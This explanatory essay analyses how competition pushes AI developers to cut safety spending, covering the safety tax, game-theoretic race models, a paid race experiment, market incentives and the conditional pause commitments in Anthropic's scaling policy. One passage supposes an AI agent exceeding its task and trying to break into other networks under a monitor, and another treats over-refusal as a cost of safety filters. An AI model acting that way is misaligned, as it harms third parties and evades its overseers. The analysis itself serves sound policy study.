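# Competitive pressure on cautious AI governance: can the cost of safety controls be cut without removing them?

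## The problem: careful developers pay costs that their rivals avoid

Companies that build artificial intelligence test a new system before release, filter its answers, limit who may use it and have people approve some of its actions. These precautions take time and money, and a competitor that skips them can sell earlier, or sell a product that refuses less. This gives the careful company a reason to become less careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than many of them would like.

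By late 2026 the problem had become urgent for the companies themselves. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly and warned that a commercial race to the bottom could make AI's risks worse (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On November 24 *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. An Associated Press report on WPXI that day cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

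### Terms

A *guardrail* is any control meant to prevent harm from an AI system. One example is a *classifier*, a model that reads users' requests to another model, or that model's answers, and blocks content such as requests for help with a biological weapon. *Safety friction* is the burden a guardrail places on its user, in time, computing power, staff, refused requests or forgone uses. For example, the weapons classifier will sometimes block a medical student who asks how a toxin acts on nerves. This is a *false refusal*, and it counts as safety friction because the student doesn't get an answer.

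A *safety tax* is the performance or money that a developer gives up to have a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Friction belongs to a single control, while the tax compares two whole systems. Researchers also say "alignment tax", and often count the developer's time in it. Alignment Forum's *alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the two ends of the scale. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. With a total tax the safe version is useless, and the only choice is between unsafe AI and no AI. For the tax on reasoning ability, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give a formula:

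tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, measured before and after safety training. The tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that training a model to refuse dangerous questions greatly reduced its reasoning accuracy. They used s1.1-32B, a freely downloadable model that works through problems in long written steps, and it gave harmful answers to 60.4% of 1,000 dangerous questions. They then trained it for ten minutes on eight chips, using 1,000 examples of such questions paired with short, flat refusals. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science problems fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, a tax of about 31 points. The model that s1.1-32B was built from, which had no training in long reasoning, scored 40.8%, so the refusal training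 removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. The experiment is good evidence that the tax can be steep, but the model is small by current standards and the method crude, so we can't infer much about the size of the tax for the largest models.

Those largest models are usually the ones at issue. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. One example is the unreleased research version of Claude with which, Mills reports, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

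A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that since February 2026, Anthropic has promised delays under this policy only while it believes it has a "significant lead". Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a Californian law, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

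### What friction consists of

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay Jan Leike wrote no later than January 2023 while at OpenAI, sorts the costs into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Slightly finer categories help when analyzing competition, because customers notice only some of these costs.

Careful developers face delays, which can shrink with practice. According to Leike, OpenAI first needed about nine months to turn GPT-3, a model that merely continued text, into one that followed instructions. A similar job took about three months when OpenAI could reuse data and code from the first. Leike expected this gain to run out once models became too capable for the same techniques to work on them.

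Computing power is a running cost, because a classifier has to process every request, and nearly all requests are harmless. Leike suggests measuring lost performance in computing power too, by asking how much extra computation the safer model needs to match the unsafe model's score. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. He thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch between models.

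When a developer assigns staff to safety, it has fewer people to build its next product. Leike roughly guessed that the instruction-following version of GPT-3 cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself, counting researchers, paid human raters and computation. More recently, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after already moving dozens, mainly from the teams that train and run its models.

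Customers experience false refusals directly. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them than DALL·E 2. Leike, who gives this example, warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

Careful developers also lose business from the uses they refuse to allow. Anthropic refused to let its models serve autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios also notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days. This suggests that a refusal can win customers, although a few days of downloads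 are weak evidence about revenue.

Some safety work even makes a model more appealing to users. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with instruction training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the comparison left out content restrictions, which give customers a reason to leave if they want prohibited content or something that resembles it. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, listed among its risks that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Because prospectuses list even remote risks, Anthropic was acknowledging that a slowdown is possible, not estimating its size.

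### Four kinds of rival

The pressure depends on who the competitor is, and it is usually another frontier developer. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a few weeks of testing per model is a significant share of the lead.

Foreign developers are further behind, but they answer to other governments. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Developers of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, pose a related problem wherever they are based, because they cannot enforce guardrails on other people's computers. Huang and colleagues needed only minutes to retrain a downloaded model to refuse, and a user who wants to train refusals out has the same access to the model.

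An attacker, such as a criminal group that uses AI to break into computer networks, follows no rules and does not compete for the developer's customers. Loosening a guardrail to keep up with attackers therefore makes commercial sense only if it makes the product more useful to the people who defend against them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts AI systems among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A filter that blocks a hospital's security team along with attackers reduces safety as well as sales.

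Companies that use AI but don't develop it also face competitive pressure to be less careful. Suppose two insurers buy the same model to settle claims. One has an employee check every decision, and the other checks one in fifty. The second insurer will settle claims faster and at lower cost, at least until its mistakes are discovered. Because both use the same model, no control the developer adds would remove this pressure.

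### An invented example: a lead of eight weeks

In a made-up example, a careful developer is eight weeks ahead of its only rival. Both work at the same speed, except that the careful developer spends three extra weeks testing each model before releasing it and starting the next. Its lead shrinks to five weeks after the first release and two after the second, and after the third it is a week behind. If the extra testing took one week, the developer would not lose its lead until the eighth release.

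The developer can respond in four ways. It can drop the test or find a way to run it in one week. It can run the three-week test only on dangerous models, which in this example are every third release. Or it can get the rival to spend the same three weeks on testing, through an agreement or a law.

| Response | Extra weeks per release, compared with the rival | Releases until the lead is gone | Protection |
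| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on alone | 3 | 3 | Full test of the developer's own models |
| Drop the control | 0 | Never | None from this test |
| Make it cheaper | 1 | 8 | Unchanged, if the quick test catches as much |
| Apply it selectively | 1 on average | 9 | Unchanged for every third release, none for the others |
| Make the rival carry it too | 0 | Never | Full test of both developers' models |

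Two of the responses preserve the lead permanently but have opposite effects on safety, so the developer's competitive position doesn't show whether anyone is still protected. The time the careful developer loses per release depends only on the difference between the two companies' testing times. If a law made the rival spend two weeks on tests, the careful developer would lose one week per release, the same as if it had cut its own test from three weeks to one.

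These options fit fairly well with an older distinction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, between paying the safety tax and reducing it. EA Forum's *alignment tax* divides paying into persuading individual actors to pay and helping groups pay together. Making controls cheaper or more selective reduces the tax, binding the rival to the same controls is a way of paying together, and dropping the control is declining to pay.

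The example depends on the lead being worth having, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be. A company that arrives late can learn from the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces less uncertainty about regulation. In some studies, latecomers do better more often than pioneers. Where arriving late is no disadvantage, a three-week delay for testing does the developer little harm and the competitive pressure is weak.

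This case also involves the easiest kind of rival to regulate, another American developer. An American law could bind that developer and both insurers, but it would not directly bind a Chinese company, and the attacker would ignore it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. If he is right about how long it would take, shortening a test from three weeks to one would not close the gap.

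### Two meanings of "loosening"

When people say that a company has loosened its guardrails, they may mean that it now accepts more danger, or that it gets the same protection with less time, money or annoyance. A critic and a company spokesman can both accurately say that the same change "loosened" the guardrails and mean different things.

Huang and colleagues give a clear example of the harmful kind. They also trained s1.1-32B on milder refusals, which came after a long written chain of reasoning. Average accuracy then fell only to 56.3%, so the tax was 7 points instead of 31. But the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the dangerous questions, compared with 0.8% after training on the blunt refusals. Anyone who looked only at the tax would have missed this difference and considered the milder training a great improvement.

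In the same study, the milder safety training lowered the score of another model, LIMO32B, by about 8 points on a test of doctoral-level science questions, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The developer of such a model could drop the training without making the model measurably less safe. Removing a control therefore doesn't always weaken safety, and a large loss of capability doesn't prove that a control works.

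Sun and colleagues claim that their method keeps or improves a model's safety without reducing its reasoning ability. At each step of training, they compute one direction of change that would make the model safer and another that would make it reason better. When the two conflict, they subtract from the safety direction the part that works against reasoning, so to a first approximation the step does not reduce reasoning ability. The subtracted part also contributed to safety, and they acknowledge that a severe conflict can remove much of the safety signal. To limit this loss, they train on the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. They report better safety scores and intact reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematics supports only the claim about reasoning, and only approximately. The claim that safety is preserved rests on experiments, so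 its reliability depends on the quality of the safety tests.

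## How competition reduces spending on safety

A developer in a race can be only as careful about safety as its lead allows. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates this limit in a model simple enough to work through by hand. Economists have since replaced most of the model's assumptions. Competition still makes developers less careful in most of the newer models, but results differ on whether a third or fourth competitor adds to the danger, and under some conditions competitors launch too late instead of too early.

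### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. After that, only the winner's precautions matter. With probability s its AI works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

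Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.7 and Team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1, so B gains nothing if A wins. If both chose complete safety, A would win by 0.2 and nobody would cause a disaster. But B could overtake A by lowering its safety level to 0.7, which would give it a 70% chance of success. A then has to cut its own precautions, B cuts again, and this continues until B has none left. At that point, A can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than about 0.2. A still wins, as it would have with complete safety, but now with an 80% chance of disaster.

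In general, the leader's safety level (s) is its lead divided by the enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. To overtake the leader, B has to choose a safety level below s minus the lead, and that level is also B's chance of success. If B accepts defeat instead, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). This becomes the better choice for B once s has fallen to lead/e. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead of 0.2 lets A keep a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster falls to 60%.

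In this model, a developer gives up one unit of capability for complete safety, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that sacrifice. Nobody knows how large any real developer's lead is in those units, so the 80% isn't a forecast. The leader's safety in the model depends on its lead relative to the capability it would give up for precautions. Halving that sacrifice would help the leader as much as doubling its lead, provided nobody uses the regained capability to go faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that a government can subsidize one developer enough for it to win and still be very safe.

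Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when luck decides who is ahead. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
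| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and falls as μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, increases. With two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, raising μ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 67% to 23%, because the leader usually has a large enough lead to take full safety precautions. However, extra teams reduce the risk when μ is high and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take fewer precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

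In the Armstrong model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. This could count against having developers publish how capable their unreleased models are. However, Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds that publicly known capabilities are less dangerous than privately known ones unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage nearly settles who wins. The race in the Armstrong model is as decisive as possible, because the highest score always wins, but even there public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the table's columns for lower enmity.

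Cutting safety to compete also hurts the competitors themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for firms and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff. For two hostile firms that know each other's capabilities, with μ = 1, the payoff is about 0.17 each, compared with 0.5 each if both had to be completely safe. Both would therefore gain from a binding promise of complete safety made before they knew who was ahead, but a firm that kept such a promise alone would lose out. This is why Askell and colleagues treat weak safety spending as a collective action problem, which companies may have to solve together.

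### Does every extra competitor make things worse?

In the Armstrong model, choosing to be safe slows a team down but doesn't use up money or staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

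*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), published a year earlier by one of these economists, presents a model with a different answer. Each player chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and a player's chance of winning is its own x^α divided by the sum of every player's x^α, where α measures how much the strength of a technology affects who wins. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

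A player that is stricter than its loosest rival therefore gives up part of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in equilibrium, when no player gains by changing course alone, all players choose the same restrictions. The player that most wants to win determines how loose these restrictions can be, however cautious the others are. If α is high enough, all players drop all restrictions, even if winning is worth very little to them compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

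But players in Polborn's model are more careful when there are more of them. When N players are equally loose, one player's gain from loosening slightly is proportional to α(N − 1)/N². The fraction (N − 1)/N² falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage seldom decides a contest with many entrants. Two players are therefore the worst case, as long as the prize is small compared with the catastrophe.

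In both models, a single developer is safer than two. The effect of adding a third depends on what developers have to give up for safety. Real developers have to assign staff and computing power to safety work, but restraint in the 2025 model uses neither, which is a reason to prefer the later model. However, the later model's result about the number of developers relies on a fixed pool of resources, and a new AI company usually brings money from its own investors. The effect of an extra competitor is therefore uncertain, and neither model gives enough support for policies that would merge developers or keep new ones out.

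### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two firms race for a system that would be worth 100 to the winner. Whoever wins, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 200. The winner's expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and the loser's is −0.4 × 200 = −80. A firm with an even chance of winning therefore expects −50 if it races, but −80 if it drops out and its rival carries on.

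So each firm stays in the race, although both would be better off if both stopped. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win. In the example, however, both firms keep racing because neither is sure that the other has stopped. If a firm were sure, it would not want to race, since −20 is worse than nothing.

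*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from the theory of real options, which values the ability to wait. It finds that a greater risk of catastrophe doesn't deter competitors from deploying, and widens the range of conditions in which they deploy even though society would be better off if they waited. This reasoning holds only if a catastrophe harms a firm equally whoever causes it. A firm that expects to be sued or to lose its licence or customers only after its own accident has a reason to be careful, which these models leave out.

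The argument could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about a technology they are building as fast as they can. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve them of the pressure to keep pace. Amodei's request that the whole industry slow down fits this account, but it is only weak evidence for the model because it could be explained equally well by a belief that his company is more careful than the others.

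Other results from the model are more encouraging. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals should slow down too. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also make it safer, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* also describes an equilibrium in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

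### Launching too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how two firms decide whether to release AI systems that may be unsafe. In the first period, each firm can either launch its system, after which the market learns whether it is safe, or hold it back for a beta test, which gives less certain information. A firm that launches an unsafe system can withdraw it in the second period, but pays for only part of the harm. The first firm to launch gets a larger market share. The two systems are likely to share faults because they use similar methods.

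Choi and colleagues assume that an early launch loses money on average in the first period. If beta tests are perfect, a launch reveals nothing that a test wouldn't, so two firms maximising their joint profit would both wait. As competitors, they may both launch at once, each seeking a larger market share. This is more likely when their systems are similar. A head start is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe, because the firms compete for customers only in that case.

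The opposite can happen if beta tests are poor and the two systems have exactly the same faults. Each firm can then learn everything it needs to know from the other's launch, at no cost. Each wants the other to launch first, so one or both may hold back even though launching together would earn them more in total.

In the cases between these extremes, what firms do depends largely on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. Firms race when the probability is fairly low and wait for each other when it is higher. When it is very high, neither launches, which is also what they would decide if they cooperated. In some cases a firm launches early only because it expects its rival to do so, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

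"Too late" here means later than would maximize the firms' joint profit, which may not be too late for everyone else. If a catastrophe would do great harm to society, they find that it is best for neither firm to launch in the first period, as long as the second period doesn't count for too much more than the first. A firm that selfishly waits for its rival to find the faults is then doing what the public would want.

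In the model, a firm can also withdraw a dangerous system before it does further harm. This is realistic for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, but not for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. Withdrawal also comes too late if the first accident is catastrophic. In both cases, learning from a rival's launch is a much worse substitute for testing.

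### An experiment with paid participants

These results all follow from assumptions about how rational players would behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. The main statistical analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

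Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Players also earned points each round. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

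A player who made Unsafe moves and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who made Unsafe moves half the time and won had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points, even at a maximum risk of 90%. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 7 points at the 90% maximum and 27 at the 60% maximum. In the 10% group, each could expect about 61 points, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

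Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses. The first was that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between six gambles, would predict their moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

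The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants behaved differently from their original predictions. This group chose Unsafe more often, about 64% of the time. But it played after the others had finished, and more of its members were South African (69%, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group). In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

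The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. The clearest finding was that people tended to answer an Unsafe move with an Unsafe move. In the most complete regression, a rival's Unsafe move had a coefficient of 0.607, so it multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the probability rises from 50% to about 65%. The estimate applies to participants who had just played Safe and were at about the average position in the race.

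The preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe moves, gives a weaker result. The odds rose by a factor of only about 1.3, and the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The larger estimate may therefore come partly from pairs in which both players were bold to begin with, rather than from one player reacting to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as cause and effect.

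The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. The two full specifications differed only in whether they included the player's first move, and this effect was significant in one (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate had the opposite sign, meaning that a larger lead went with more Unsafe moves.

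A game like this can show that certain incentives are enough to produce a certain behaviour in ordinary people. The participants took large risks with their own earnings, and their taste for gambling didn't predict who would do so. This is some evidence against the idea that only unusually reckless people cut corners in a race. However, no participants developed the technology alone, so the experiment can't measure how much competition increased the number of Unsafe moves.

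The step from participants to firms is even larger. Each participant decided alone, within two minutes, over a prize of £2, while an AI company has months, lawyers, employees who may object, and a reputation to protect. Participants also saw every move their rival made, but a developer often doesn't know how thoroughly a competitor tests its models. Firms may copy rumoured carelessness as readily as participants copied the carelessness they saw, or they may pay less attention to what they can't observe. Finally, an Unsafe player could hurt only themselves, whereas many of the dangers of AI fall on other people, and the experiment provides no evidence about how firms weigh those dangers.

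### Safety that customers pay for

Most of these models treat safety as a handicap, but businesses that buy AI may be willing to pay for safety because unreliable systems cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency can reduce such accidents by training the AI model further on the agency's own data, or by paying the supplier to make the model safer for everyone.

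In Tsoy's model, accidents raise an agency's cost for each sale. Safety training lowers that cost, with diminishing returns. An agency with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking business from its competitors. This gives it a reason to invest in safety that it wouldn't have if the agencies acted together. Tsoy concludes that competition generally leads these agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

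We can put numbers into his formulas. Suppose that two agencies offer similar services and each has costs of 0.5 per sale, where 1 is the most that any customer would pay. One agency trains its chatbot to make fewer mistakes, which lowers its costs to 0.4. Before it pays for the training, its profit rises by about 78%, and its competitor's falls by about 25%. Roughly a third of what the first agency gains is profit that the second one loses. (The figures assume that the services are 80% interchangeable. The more alike they are, the more business the safer agency takes.)

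The supplier of the model has weaker incentives to invest in safety. It pays for safety training that benefits every agency, but because it has to bargain with each of them over fees, it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest less than would be best even for the industry. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position whenever other companies build products on their models, so the favorable finding about competition applies more to their customers than to them.

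Two assumptions limit Tsoy's argument. He assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, because developers can avoid the safety tax by training on the right mixture of data. Huang and colleagues measured a steep tax after crude refusal training, so developers don't avoid it automatically. Tsoy also considers only lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. His result about accidents that cost the buyer money therefore doesn't contradict the Armstrong model, which is about a disaster that only the winner's own caution can prevent.

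Buyers will pay for a guardrail mainly when they would be hurt without it. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data or make up figures in its accounts, because it would notice the damage and know which supplier to blame. Hardly any buyer will pay extra for a filter that stops a stranger from designing a biological weapon, because the possible victims aren't the developer's customers, and most customers notice such a filter only when it wrongly refuses a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace.

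Some guardrails protect both the company that buys them and other people. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its computer network, and a monitor stops the agent whenever it goes beyond its task. The monitor protects the company's files, so the company has a reason to buy it. It also protects other people's networks if the agent tries to break into them. But the company will pay only for as much monitoring as its own files justify. A cheaper monitor that watches the internal network and ignores outgoing attacks would suit the company almost as well.

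Liability can give a developer a reason to prevent harm to others. Choi and colleagues find that a firm without competitors will launch at the right time for society if and only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps as profit, with the rest of the benefit going to consumers. A firm that keeps a fifth of the benefit has the right incentives if it pays for a fifth of the harm, but it will be too willing to launch if it pays for only a hundredth. With competitors, even the right amount of liability may not be enough, since each firm still gains customers by launching first.

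## Safety rules that are relaxed when rivals have weaker ones

Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only under conditions that depend on its competitors, and OpenAI reserves the right to weaken a safeguard if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without one. Both policies draw on the *marginal-risk argument*, which holds that a developer may relax a safeguard because rivals already expose the world to the same danger. The argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse but poor for accidents. Governments use a version of this argument when they loosen their rules to keep up with other countries.

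### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. If its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, it would have to stop. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the policy that bound the company.

Anthropic's promise had an exception for rivals' behavior from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press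 the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, allows the company to continue unless one of a few situations requires it to delay. Previously, the company had to stop unless it could justify an exception.

The new policy has two lists of precautions. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, including keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. The second covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. For a model that could help experts develop new biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more uses. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to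 show that even a well-funded group would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model.

An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic will delay a model to meet the stricter standard. The appendix applies mainly to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
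| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close race with a competitor whose precautions are weak or unknown | None |

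The last row is not in Anthropic's appendix. It covers the case that the other three rows leave out, which is also the case where competitive pressure is strongest. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The first two commitments require clear or strong evidence about rivals, so when Anthropic doesn't know what rivals are doing, it usually has no duty to delay.

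The first row describes a situation like that of the leader in the Armstrong model, which can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second row is the kind of conditional promise that could help competitors cooperate, because a rival that takes expensive precautions knows Anthropic won't undercut it. But the promise applies only if every competitor near the frontier is careful, so one careless company releases Anthropic from it.

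The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This overstates the change in that Anthropic may still choose to stop. It also understates the change, because the competitor doesn't need to have released anything, only to have come close enough that Anthropic no longer considers its own lead significant.

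### What has changed since February 2026

Anthropic left the three commitments unchanged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, but added a statement about pausing voluntarily. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), readers had found the February text unclear on this point, so in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" a pause even where the appendix doesn't require one.

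Anthropic has also changed its definition of a highly capable model, which determines when the first two commitments apply. In February, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include the automation of research. The doubling is measured in results, not effort. If computing power and better algorithms would normally make AI training 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times as effective, the same as two normal years.

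Since July, a steady or slowing pace of progress doesn't count as crossing Anthropic's threshold, however much AI contributed to it. Suppose progress would have halved without AI research tools, but the tools kept it level. The pace would then be double what it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. It argues that such a trend could simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

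On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the share filing. In it, Anthropic bases this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible, but they make it hard to tell whether Anthropic now has a "highly capable" model under the appendix. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

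METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold months earlier, by July 15, but agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August report. According to Zinner, it calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just under the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold at that point.

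Crossing the threshold may not require Anthropic to delay anything. The first commitment to delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to have if, as Amodei estimates, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second applies only if every such competitor has strong safety measures. The threshold does bring more scrutiny, because Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on highly capable models if it has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk.

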